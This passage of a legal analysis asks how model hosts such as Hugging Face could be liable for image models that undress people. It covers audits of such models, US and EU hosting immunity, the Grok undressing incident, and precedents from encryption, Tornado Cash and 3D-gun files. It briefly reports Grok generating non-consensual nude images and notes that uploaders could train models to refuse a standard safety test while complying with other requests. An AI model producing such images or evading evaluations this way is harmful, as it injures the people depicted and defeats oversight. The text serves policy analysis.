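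A host could build such a test by automating the audit's plain request and having a second program check each result for nudity. Spaces are easier to test this way because they already run on the host's computers with every part in place. To test a stored adapter, the host must find the larger model that it modifies, and often the word that activates it. An uploader who expects the test can also train a model to refuse the standard request and comply with a different one.

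The cost depends on how many models the host tests. On Hugging Face, about 48,000 models, or 1.5% of repositories, attract nearly all downloads. If each test took five minutes, testing them all would take 4,000 machine-hours, or about a week on 24 machines. The actual burden would be lower because most of those models do not generate images, although large models need expensive hardware and new versions appear constantly. Cost is therefore a weak objection for Hugging Face if the duty covers only popular image and video models, but a stronger one if it covers every upload.

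Wrong results are a more serious problem. If the test wrongly flagged 2% of 48,000 models, staff would have to find and correct 960 mistakes. Even an accurate test would flag both File A and File D, so a sensible rule would treat a positive result as a reason to look at the page, ask the uploader for safeguards or restrict access.

eSafety's guide acknowledges a similar limit. It warns that classifiers vary in accuracy on complex material and may wrongly flag some groups of users more than others, and it recommends human review and a chance to appeal. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the standard itself gives the uploader of a model no right to object, or even to receive reasons.

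A host cannot lawfully generate child abuse images, so it would have to infer the risk that a model will produce them from whether the model will undress adults. The Australian draft would have let the Commissioner test online services under false identities and generate material with them, including with AI, as long as making the material was not itself an offence. University researchers with approval could have tested a service's features under false identities, but the draft did not expressly let them generate material.

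### Restricted downloads and scaled duties

A rule could also require hosts to restrict downloads of any model that fails a risk test, using the login and contact requirements that Gorwa and Veale call friction. The host would then know who had downloaded the model, which might deter a pupil from making fake nude images of a classmate and would help the police if he made them anyway. It would also create a list of people who downloaded sensitive but lawful tools, and researchers in some countries have good reason to stay off such a list. The measure works best on new models that have not yet spread.

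Legislators, including the EU's, already scale duties to the size of a service. Under the Australian standard, what is appropriate depends partly on scale and reach, and generative AI services with at least a million monthly users in Australia must invest in better safety technology. For model hosts, the popularity of a file may be a better measure. A duty to test any image model above a certain number of downloads would cover most of the use with a small share of the work needed to test every model.

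However, a file's popularity is a poor guide to how much it can harm one person. File B, the adapter trained on a private woman's face, might have twelve downloads, one of them by the man who is harassing her. An uploader could also post several copies to keep each one below the threshold. A second duty, based on what a file was designed to do, would deal with both problems. A host would have to remove a file once it learned that the file was made to undress people or to imitate a private person without consent, however few people had downloaded it. This duty would need a workable reporting channel more than testing.

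Small hosts would find even these duties hard. A volunteer archive has no machines to spare for tests and nobody to review the results. It might close, block Australian visitors as the nudifier company did, or ignore the law. If the careful small hosts closed and the careless ones stayed, strict rules would strengthen the largest companies and do little for victims. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) has sections on cost and regulatory burden. An exemption for small hosts would ease the burden, but uploaders whom Hugging Face had removed could then move to an exempt site. The Australian draft partly avoids this by making exemptions depend on low risk or minimal use in Australia and by letting the minister attach conditions. An archive of nudifiers could not credibly claim to be low-risk, though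 it might still claim to have few Australian visitors.

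## Does a host lose protection when it runs or promotes a model?

A host that runs a model has a weaker defence than one that only stores it. In both the United States and the EU, the usual protection covers information that somebody else supplied. A stored adapter fits that description, but when Millrace runs a model, its own computers create the pictures. The law is unsettled on how much protection a host keeps in that case. Promoting a model is usually less risky than running one, though the EU's Court of Justice made promotion considerably riskier there in 2026.

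### Material contribution

American judges use a test from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) to decide whether a service helped to create unlawful material. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. It made every user state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it offered set answers for describing the housemate they wanted. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the questions broke laws against housing discrimination.

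The court held that Roommates.com had partly developed the answers, because it wrote the questions and required users to answer them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008), a site may lose immunity if it "materially contributes" to the allegedly illegal content, but not if it only provides neutral tools. The site kept its immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box, where some users wrote discriminatory demands. Four years later the same court decided that the housing law did not cover the choice of a housemate, so the site won without relying on immunity.

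In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit applied the test to a gossip site whose editor chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. The site remained immune, because choosing to publish a defamatory post is not what makes the post defamatory. Some judges set a lower threshold for losing immunity. Goldman criticises a ruling against the data company LiveRamp in which the judge refused immunity to a defendant that "contributes to or shapes" content. A host that runs a model would find it very hard to stay immune under that standard.

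### Is a generated picture someone else's information?

Suppose a visitor gives Millrace's demonstration of File A, the general image editor, a photograph of a clothed woman and asks it to undress her. Millrace can argue that the visitor chose the photograph and the result, that the uploader supplied the model, and that its own computers were a neutral tool. A company that trained its own model cannot blame an uploader, so it has to rely more heavily on the argument that the output derives from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* considers the argument that a chatbot only "remixes" information that other people wrote. The article rejects that argument where the false statement did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also rearrange words they have encountered and are still liable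 for defamation.

The case against Millrace rests on the words "in whole or in part" in the statute's definition of a content provider. The nudity makes the picture unlawful, and it was not in the photograph. The visitor asked for it, but the model drew it on Millrace's machine. The neutral-tool argument is doubtful because File A, unlike a word processor, adds to what its user supplies. It draws a body that the visitor had never seen and probably could not have drawn. The argument is still stronger for Millrace than for the maker of the model.

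Both lawmakers who wrote Section 230 think it does not cover what AI generates. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports this view from Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman. Senator Ron Wyden, his Democratic co-author, repeated it in January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to undress women in images. Their opinions do not bind judges, who interpret the words Congress passed.

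No appeals court appears to have decided the question, and the trial rulings mostly concern platforms that use AI on other people's material. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares three of these rulings from the federal court in northern California. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the judge held that a platform kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) suggest that a platform might lose immunity if it uses generative AI to improve or rewrite advertisements.

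Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, contrasts *Bouck* with *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same month. The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write the advertisements, while the *Suddeth* plaintiffs did not because they complained about how Meta's algorithms amplified content. *Bouck* still failed in June, on the ground that federal securities law pre-empted the claims. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) summarises the two lawyers' view that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the section to generative AI, at least at the early dismissal stage.

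OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false accusation that ChatGPT generated. It won the case in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds.

### From eBay to a French navigation service

Under EU law, a host's protection depends on whether it is neutral. According to the text on BAILII, the Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a trade mark dispute, that a marketplace can store offers, set the terms of its service, charge for it and give customers general information without losing the hosting exemption. If it optimises the presentation of particular offers or promotes them, it plays an active role and cannot rely on the exemption for those offers.

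A decade later, in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court considered YouTube's automated indexing, search rankings and recommendations based on users' profiles. It held that these features were not enough to show that YouTube had specific knowledge of illegal videos (IPPT, 2021). Using software to look for infringing uploads did not make YouTube's role active either, because treating it as active would penalise hosts for trying to combat infringement.

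The ruling of 16 June 2026 is harder on hosts. Coyote System, a French company, provides a navigation service whose users report roadside checks to one another. French law lets the authorities temporarily forbid such services to pass on certain reports in a limited area. Coyote challenged the rules, arguing that it was only a host for its users' messages. *Information society services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that an operator controls information if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" others receive it. The operator then has no exemption, even if nobody at the company has seen the information.

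A service can still count as a host if its algorithms only categorise and index content. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), a service whose algorithms do more than this also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring duties, so a member state could require it to check everything.

A month later the Court applied the test in a case about YouTube's partner programme. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 and ordered it to remove 630 videos that promoted gambling. Google shared advertising revenue with the videos' creator. Before admitting a channel to the programme, it reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, or their titles and descriptions. The judgment, reproduced on the German law firm site kanzlei.biz as *EuGH* (2026), treats this review as giving Google knowledge of the channel's essential content,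 whether a person or a program does it. Google therefore could not rely on the exemption. An outside complaint, or a standard check applied to every upload, would not have had that effect.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) that the Coyote ruling goes too far, because every host has some control over what it stores and nearly every large platform uses an algorithm to order it. EFF thinks control should mean control of the content itself. It notes that in 2021 the Court let YouTube keep the liability exemption in principle although YouTube ranked and recommended videos, but concedes that the case was mainly about knowledge. It also points out that the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommendation systems in detail without withdrawing the exemption from platforms that use them, and that legislators rejected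 proposals to withdraw it. EFF fears that platforms will monitor users and delete lawful material to protect themselves.

The argument from the DSA is the strongest, because both 2026 rulings interpret the older E-Commerce Directive. But the Act kept the same exemption, and one of its recitals still denies it to a service whose active role gives it "knowledge of, or control over" the information. Conventus Law doubts that this wording would lead to a different result, but suggests that the Act's additional duties could lead the Court to change course. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reads the rulings more narrowly than the EFF does. It notes that the Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* with approval, so basic recommendations should still be safe, and that a host loses the exemption only if its algorithm sets priorities in the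 host's own interest. That phrase comes from the gambling judgment and is not much of a limit, since a commercial host presumably makes recommendations because they are good for business.

### Search, ranking and recommendation

A host that adds a search box is still doing little more than storing files. According to the ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit*, the *Roommates* judges said that a dating site whose users search by sex or religion keeps its immunity as long as it does not contribute to any illegality. In the EU, the Coyote ruling permits this kind of indexing. But the host's own labels could put its protection at risk. If Millrace added a "removes clothes" filter to its search page, it would be helping visitors find files for that purpose and could no longer claim to be sorting them neutrally.

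A European court would probably accept ranking by date or number of downloads as categorisation, because the rule is simple and treats every file alike. A "trending" list puts the host's protection at greater risk, because the host decides how much each signal counts and can favour files that keep visitors on the site. Selling the top place is riskier still. Edge Hill University, commenting on the Coyote ruling, says that a platform that sells priority will find it harder to claim that it merely stores or indexes information. In the United States, choosing the order of other people's material generally counts as part of publishing it.

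American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a host's recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim about how Facebook's algorithm spread racist material. A host that suggests "similar models" beside each file is therefore better protected in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, than in the Third, which includes Pennsylvania.

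A host whose staff choose a file for the home page is fairly well protected in the United States, because selecting a file does not make it unlawful, but poorly protected in Europe. Under *L'Oréal*, a marketplace that promotes a particular offer cannot rely on the exemption for it, and an employee who picks a file has usually read its description. In the Ultraman case, the Hangzhou court also counted home page recommendations against the platform.

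### Demonstrations, paid inference and bounties

A host first takes part in producing a model's output when it provides free computing for demonstrations. On Hugging Face, users write most of these demonstrations, called Spaces, so the most likely operator is the person who combined the model with a web page. The host can compare itself to a cloud company that rents servers to other people's websites, and the DSA's recitals do list cloud computing and web hosting among hosting services. This is a reasonably good defence for the application that the user uploaded, but a weaker one for the pictures it generates, because nobody uploaded those.

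How Millrace selects demonstrations also matters. If it gives every user the same small allowance of computing time, it learns nothing about what they build. If its staff review applications and award free processors to the best ones, they examine each application's essential content, much as Google examined channels. A European court could then find that Millrace knew what the application did. In either case, the British clauses on generators would not cover running the application, because they protect only storage.

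Paid inference is the service least like storage. A host that sells generated pictures usually decides which models to offer, sets their defaults and promises the customer a result. Charging money does not by itself remove the exemption, since *L'Oréal* allows a marketplace to be paid for its service. But the host often presents the service under its own name, so it may count as a provider under the EU's AI Act, and the ban on nudifiers could apply to it directly. Copyright owners also have a simpler claim, because the host's own machines make the copy. The Guangzhou court found direct infringement on that basis.

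Whether a host loses protection by taking commissions or offering bounties depends on how much it knows and what it asks for. An automatic fee on each sale resembles the percentage eBay takes. A creator programme that admits uploaders after reviewing their models resembles YouTube's partner programme, and the host would probably lose the EU exemption for those uploaders' files.

Bounties that users offer one another are still mainly the users' own posts. If Millrace's bounty form had an empty box and a user typed in a request for nudes of a named actress, the request would be like an "Additional Comment" under *Roommates*. A form that required a real person's name and the type of nudity would resemble the questionnaire in that case. The host takes part most clearly when it funds the bounty itself, because it is then paying someone to make the file.

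### The proceedings over Grok

The inquiries into Grok concern a service with no third-party uploader to hold responsible. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly in its replies, and some showed children. xAI had developed Grok and also owned X, so one business had trained the model, run it and published its output.

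The regulators relied on the company's own duties:

- Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect British users from illegal content.
- California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later, and then demanded that it stop producing and distributing the images.
- The European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA on 26 January. They concern whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its service in the EU.
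- Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February under the General Data Protection Regulation, because the pictures involved the personal data of real people.

None of these proceedings depends on whether a generated picture counts as hosted information. The Commission could act because X is a very large platform with a duty to manage wider risks, a duty no model host appears to have. In Britain, Ofcom could act over the sharing of pictures on X but not over pictures made in the separate Grok app. Millrace lets users share files, as X lets them share posts, but a demonstration that shows its result only to the user who requested it would raise the same difficulty as the Grok app.

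X announced in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It could do this by changing its own system, without asking users to update anything. A host that runs a model can make the same kind of correction, so regulators have good reason to expect more from it.

### File A as a download and as a demonstration

Suppose first that Millrace offers File A only as a download. A man finds it through the search box, runs it on his own computer and uses it to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph. Millrace has only stored and indexed the file, so it keeps both its Section 230 defence and its EU exemption. If Millrace's staff had recommended File A on the home page as a good tool for holiday pictures, Millrace would probably have lost the EU exemption for that page. That loss would matter little unless the file, or supplying it, turned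 out to be unlawful, and a general editor is not unlawful merely because somebody misused it.

Suppose Millrace builds its own page where visitors can try File A by uploading a picture and typing a request. The man makes the fake there, on Millrace's computers. If his colleague sues in the United States, she can plead that Millrace helped to create the picture, and that may well be enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. She would still have to prove a wrong such as negligence. The man's request passed through Millrace's system, where a filter could have blocked it, and the AI Forensics audit is evidence that such requests are common enough to foresee. Millrace could probably not use the Minnesota law's exemption for tools that require technical skill, since the man only typed a sentence.

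In the EU, the hosting exemption would probably not cover the picture, because no user supplied it. Millrace would also be offering the editor under its own name, so a regulator could treat it as the provider of an AI system. If a plain request reliably produces a nude and the page lacks adequate safeguards, the page falls within the second case of the nudifier ban. If a user had built the page, that user would be the more obvious provider, and Millrace could more easily claim that it only hosts an application.

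The demonstration changes less under British criminal law. The protection for storage would not cover it, but prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would think Millrace offered File A for making fake nudes. Australia's standard keeps a general model platform out of the category that must test its models, even when it runs them. Millrace would still have to act once it learned that a model was being used for child abuse material.

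Millrace could greatly reduce these risks by refusing requests to undress people and checking each picture before showing it. These measures should not weaken its claim to protection. The Court of Justice has held that looking for illegal material does not make a host's role active, and the US judge in *Ryan* took a similar view of AI moderation. However, the measures protect people only on Millrace's page, because a visitor it refuses can still download File A.

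## How did the law treat encryption software?

The United States used to treat strong encryption software as a weapon. Until 2000, a programmer generally needed an export licence to put it on a public website, because foreigners could download it. Today almost anyone can publish the source code, and a site that stores it has very little to check. Around 2000, American appeals courts also held that computer code can be speech under the First Amendment, but gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Encryption is an obvious precedent for model hosts, since it also concerned powerful files that anyone could copy, but it is an easier case because encryption mostly protects the person who uses it.

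### A licence to publish

Encryption makes a message unreadable without a key. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, so the State Department listed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the 1990s, federal investigators opened and later dropped a criminal inquiry into Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread over the internet.

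In December 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement. Under its rules, anyone who made encryption software available on a website or other server that people abroad could reach was exporting it, unless they took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. If Millrace had existed in 1997, it could have counted as the exporter of every encryption program its users uploaded.

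The US Commerce Department exempted most other software from export controls if it was publicly available, came out of academic research or already existed abroad, but it withheld these exemptions from encryption software. A book that contained encryption source code needed no export licence, but a floppy disk with the same code did. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

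### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two short computer programs, and later in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of them, though it cleared the paper after he sued.

Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), by two votes to one. The central issue was *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional, but only when they restrict expression, so the judges first had to decide whether source code counts as expression.

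Source code is a program written in a language that people can read. A compiler translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without telling its user anything. The majority disagreed that "one drop" of functionality could cancel the code's protection as speech. They said that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

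The licensing system then failed easily because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

Bernstein was an unusually sympathetic plaintiff. His source code could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied an essential component that he had left out. He had written it partly to show that the rules were absurd, since they controlled encryption but not the freely available functions from which he built it. The majority stressed that much software is not expressive and gave no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought that most people want encryption code to use it, and very few want to discuss it. He compared the code to a tool for building a machine.

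The decision did not remain a precedent. The court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 a judge dismissed his case and invited him to return if the government made a concrete threat.

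Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computers and law course. Officials decided that export controls covered four of the five programs he submitted. He could send the first chapter of his textbook abroad on paper, but needed a licence to send an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed its expressive side.

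The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges noted that most people cannot read a musical score, just as they cannot read source code, but musicians communicate with it. They thought a court should consider the code's function later, when it weighs the government's reasons. The test is then *intermediate scrutiny*, which is less demanding than the test for laws that target ideas. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will directly reduce it. Because Commerce had just changed the export rules, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they passed.

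### The DVD case

*Universal v. Corley* (2001) concerned how much protection code receives once a court accepts that it is speech. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, on the magazine's website. Film studios sued under Section 1201's ban on circumvention tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, and thought that this could include object code, because experienced programmers can read it. It said that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected, communication with the program's user sometimes is, and communication with other programmers can be.

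Corley lost anyway, because the judges reasoned that a recipe does nothing until a cook understands it and acts on it, whereas code can run at the click of a mouse. They therefore treated DeCSS as part speech and part device, and concluded that Congress had targeted only the device. They compared the ban to a law against skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

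Such a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to be the least restrictive option. Congress could have relied on punishing people who copied films, but the court allowed it to ban the supply of the tool as well. The trial judge had explained that a copyright owner could once trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down, but everyone who received DeCSS could send perfect copies of it to others.

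After an early court order, the defendants took DeCSS down but kept linking to other sites that had it, which they called "electronic civil disobedience". The trial judge worried that a blanket ban would deter people from ordinary linking. He required clear and convincing evidence that whoever was responsible for a link knew the program was on the other site, knew that it was unlawful to offer it, and kept the link to spread the program. The Second Circuit upheld the order against Corley without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a strict test.

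That part of the ruling matters for sites that list models without storing them. The archive that Wang and colleagues studied consists mostly of links to files on Hugging Face. If a valid American law banned supplying one of those files, the archive's operators could not assume they were safe just because someone else stored it. It would be much harder to hold Millrace liable for an ordinary search page, since Millrace would rarely know what a particular file was and would not maintain the link in order to spread it.

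These cases did not settle how every court treats code. In 2026, the Third Circuit set out its own test in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns.

### What was left for hosts to do

The rule of January 2000 let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government, usually by emailing it the web address or a copy. They did not have to wait for a reply. Under the rule, posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. Commerce later extended this treatment to object code compiled from the published source. Since 2021 it has required notification only for "non-standard" cryptography, which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods.

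This left hosts with almost no work. The publisher sends any notification, and the host does not have to check that it was sent, look for encryption in uploads or find out where visitors live. The government learns where some of the code is, but gives up the power to stop its publication.

A notification rule for models would be just as easy for Millrace to follow. It might help a regulator learn which powerful models exist, but it would do little for the woman whose face File B reproduces, because telling the regulator the file's address does not remove the file.

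### Tornado Cash

Sanctions law has caused code hosts more trouble than export control has. Tornado Cash is a privacy tool for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, where anyone can see every payment. Users put coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that shows they made a deposit without revealing which one. The pools are programs that run on Ethereum, and in 2020 the developers gave up the power to change many of them.

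On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub promptly removed the source code and suspended developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, posted copies with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

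Five weeks after the sanctions, the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, but not use it for prohibited transactions. GitHub then restored the code in read-only form, so people could view and copy it but the developers could not update it there. GitHub had therefore removed more than the Treasury required. Its caution was understandable, because companies can face penalties under sanctions law for violations they did not know about, and that law has no equivalent of the DMCA's safe harbour. It also has no counter-notice procedure that the developers could have used to challenge the removal.

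Users of Tornado Cash sued over the sanctions and won in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute allows the Treasury to block foreign "property", and the Fifth Circuit held that a program nobody can own, alter or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The decision rested on the statute, not on free speech. It would do little to help a model host, which controls the copy on its own server.

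The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the founders, has lasted longer. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict. Prosecutors argued that he could have built a service that identified its users and blocked suspicious transactions, according to The Rage, a news site that covers financial privacy. His lawyers answered that all software performs a function, so the government cannot use that as a reason to disregard its expressive side.

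Storm's lawyers also relied on *Cox*, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that an internet provider is not liable merely because it knows that customers infringe copyright. In an April 2026 reply, prosecutors called *Cox* "inapposite" and said that Storm had taken no meaningful steps to curb illicit use, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled when they filed the reply.

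Prosecutors accused Storm of helping to run a business around the code, including a website through which people used the pools, not just of publishing it. The offence is specific to moving money, so the verdict does not apply to model hosts.

### Export control of model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first American export control aimed specifically at model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule added a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted openly published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the rule therefore left most open-source development unaffected. It would not have required Hugging Face to screen its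 public models.

An article in Just Security opposed extending export controls to open models. It argued that partial limits on public information would not fully contain it, and could hold back innovation and reduce American influence. It recommended instead assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release before publication.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Commerce removed most of it, including category 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Published weights now fall under the general exemption for published technology and software, an exemption that Commerce once withheld from encryption software.

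The November rule, announced by BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, concerns remote access to advanced chips and does not replace the control on weights. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides computing above the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A host that sold hosted inference to Chinese companies on a very large scale might have to consider this rule when it bought hardware. Storing weights for download does not trigger it.

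The Commerce Department can still act against a particular closed model. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority for the order plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

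The order worked immediately because Anthropic ran the models itself. If the company had published the weights, the exemption for published material would probably have blocked the order. Commerce could narrow that exemption, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

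### How far the comparison goes

Encryption software and model weights pose the same practical problem for a government that wants to restrict them. People can copy both perfectly, both have many lawful users, and a developer in another country can publish a substitute. Bernstein's complaint about licensing also applies to weights, because officials with no deadline and no clear standard could hold up a harmless model as easily as they held up Snuffle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

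The comparison fails because of who is harmed. A person who encrypts a message protects their own privacy, and the main objection is that police and intelligence agencies may be unable to read it. The Ninth Circuit observed, in Bernstein's favour, that secure encryption might let ordinary people reclaim some of the privacy they had lost. File D instead takes privacy from the woman in the photograph, who took no part in the transaction, while its user loses nothing.

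DeCSS is a closer match for File D, since it also worked against someone who had not agreed to its use. Its defenders could at least say that it let people watch their own DVDs on computers without a licensed player, but the court still upheld the ban. File A is more like encryption, because most people presumably use a general image editor for ordinary purposes. But a victim of File A can show the host a fake picture of herself, while the government's case against Snuffle depended on what unknown foreigners might do with it.

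Judges in the DeCSS case treated the ease of copying as a reason to stop distributors early, whereas critics of export controls treat it as a reason not to impose them. Both positions are reasonable because the aims differ. An export control is meant to keep a file from a foreign government, which needs only one copy, so a single leak defeats it. Millrace removes a file to make abuse less common, which can work even if other copies exist.

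## How has the law dealt with files for 3D-printed guns?

Several American states restrict giving files for 3D-printed guns to people without a manufacturer's licence, and some laws abroad punish possession of the files. New Jersey passed the first of the state laws in 2018. It survived a free speech challenge in February 2026 because the publisher that sued had told the court too little about what its files communicate. Officials have sued or threatened publishers of gun files, but have mostly asked general hosts to cooperate. Weights resemble gun files only in part, because a gun file has one function and a shape that software can often recognise, while an image model has many functions and no such shape.

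### From the Liberator to New Jersey's statute

In May 2013 Cody Wilson's Texas organisation, Defense Distributed, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Within days the State Department told Wilson to take them down while it considered whether he needed an export licence. The department reasoned, as it had with encryption software in the 1990s, that putting a file on a public website exports it. Wilson complied, but people had already copied the files to other sites.

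Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015 over its restriction on publishing the files. The Fifth Circuit refused to lift the restriction while the case continued and did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. A group of states led by Washington State then sued the government, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. In 2020 most of the control passed to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post a file online if it is ready to print as a gun or its core part. Publishing encryption source code, by contrast, generally frees it from export control.

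In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable gun files for the state's residents, arguing that this violated public nuisance and negligence law. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute, "by any means, including the Internet", a digital model that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The ban applies to files sent to people in New Jersey who are not registered or licensed there as manufacturers. A 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the second, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Second-degree crimes in New Jersey usually carry five to ten years in prison.

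Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged New Jersey's measures in a Texas court, but a judge there moved the case to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the case should have stayed in Texas, but the New Jersey court declined to send it back and dismissed it in 2023.

### When code counts as speech

The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. The opinion, written by Krause (2026) for a three-judge panel, depends on a distinction between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, and protection, which is whether a restriction on a covered activity is unconstitutional.

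Krause agreed with the appeals courts that had ruled on encryption and DVD software that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court cannot assume coverage, because code is inherently functional. Whoever invokes the First Amendment must show that the particular use burdened by the law communicates ideas. It does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". A court should consider:

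- the technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it in practice;
- who is communicating with whom, since a programmer may address another person or only a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not rank these or say how many a plaintiff needs, but she explained why the mere possibility of expression is not enough. The Sixth Circuit had compared source code with a musical score. Krause argued that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach somebody how to rob one, though nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

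The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court treats sharing information as speech. Krause answered that in the case that helped them most, about a recorded phone call concerning a teachers' union, the Court had looked at the purpose of the sharing. She found the files more like aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as technical tools, like a compass.

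### Why the complaint failed

The complaint had two gaps. First, it did not say which files the statute restricted. Defense Distributed's collection included plain text about federal gun laws, which the statute does not cover, and various design formats that the complaint did not explain. Krause could not tell whether "files concerning" the Liberator were printing instructions or a history of the pistol.

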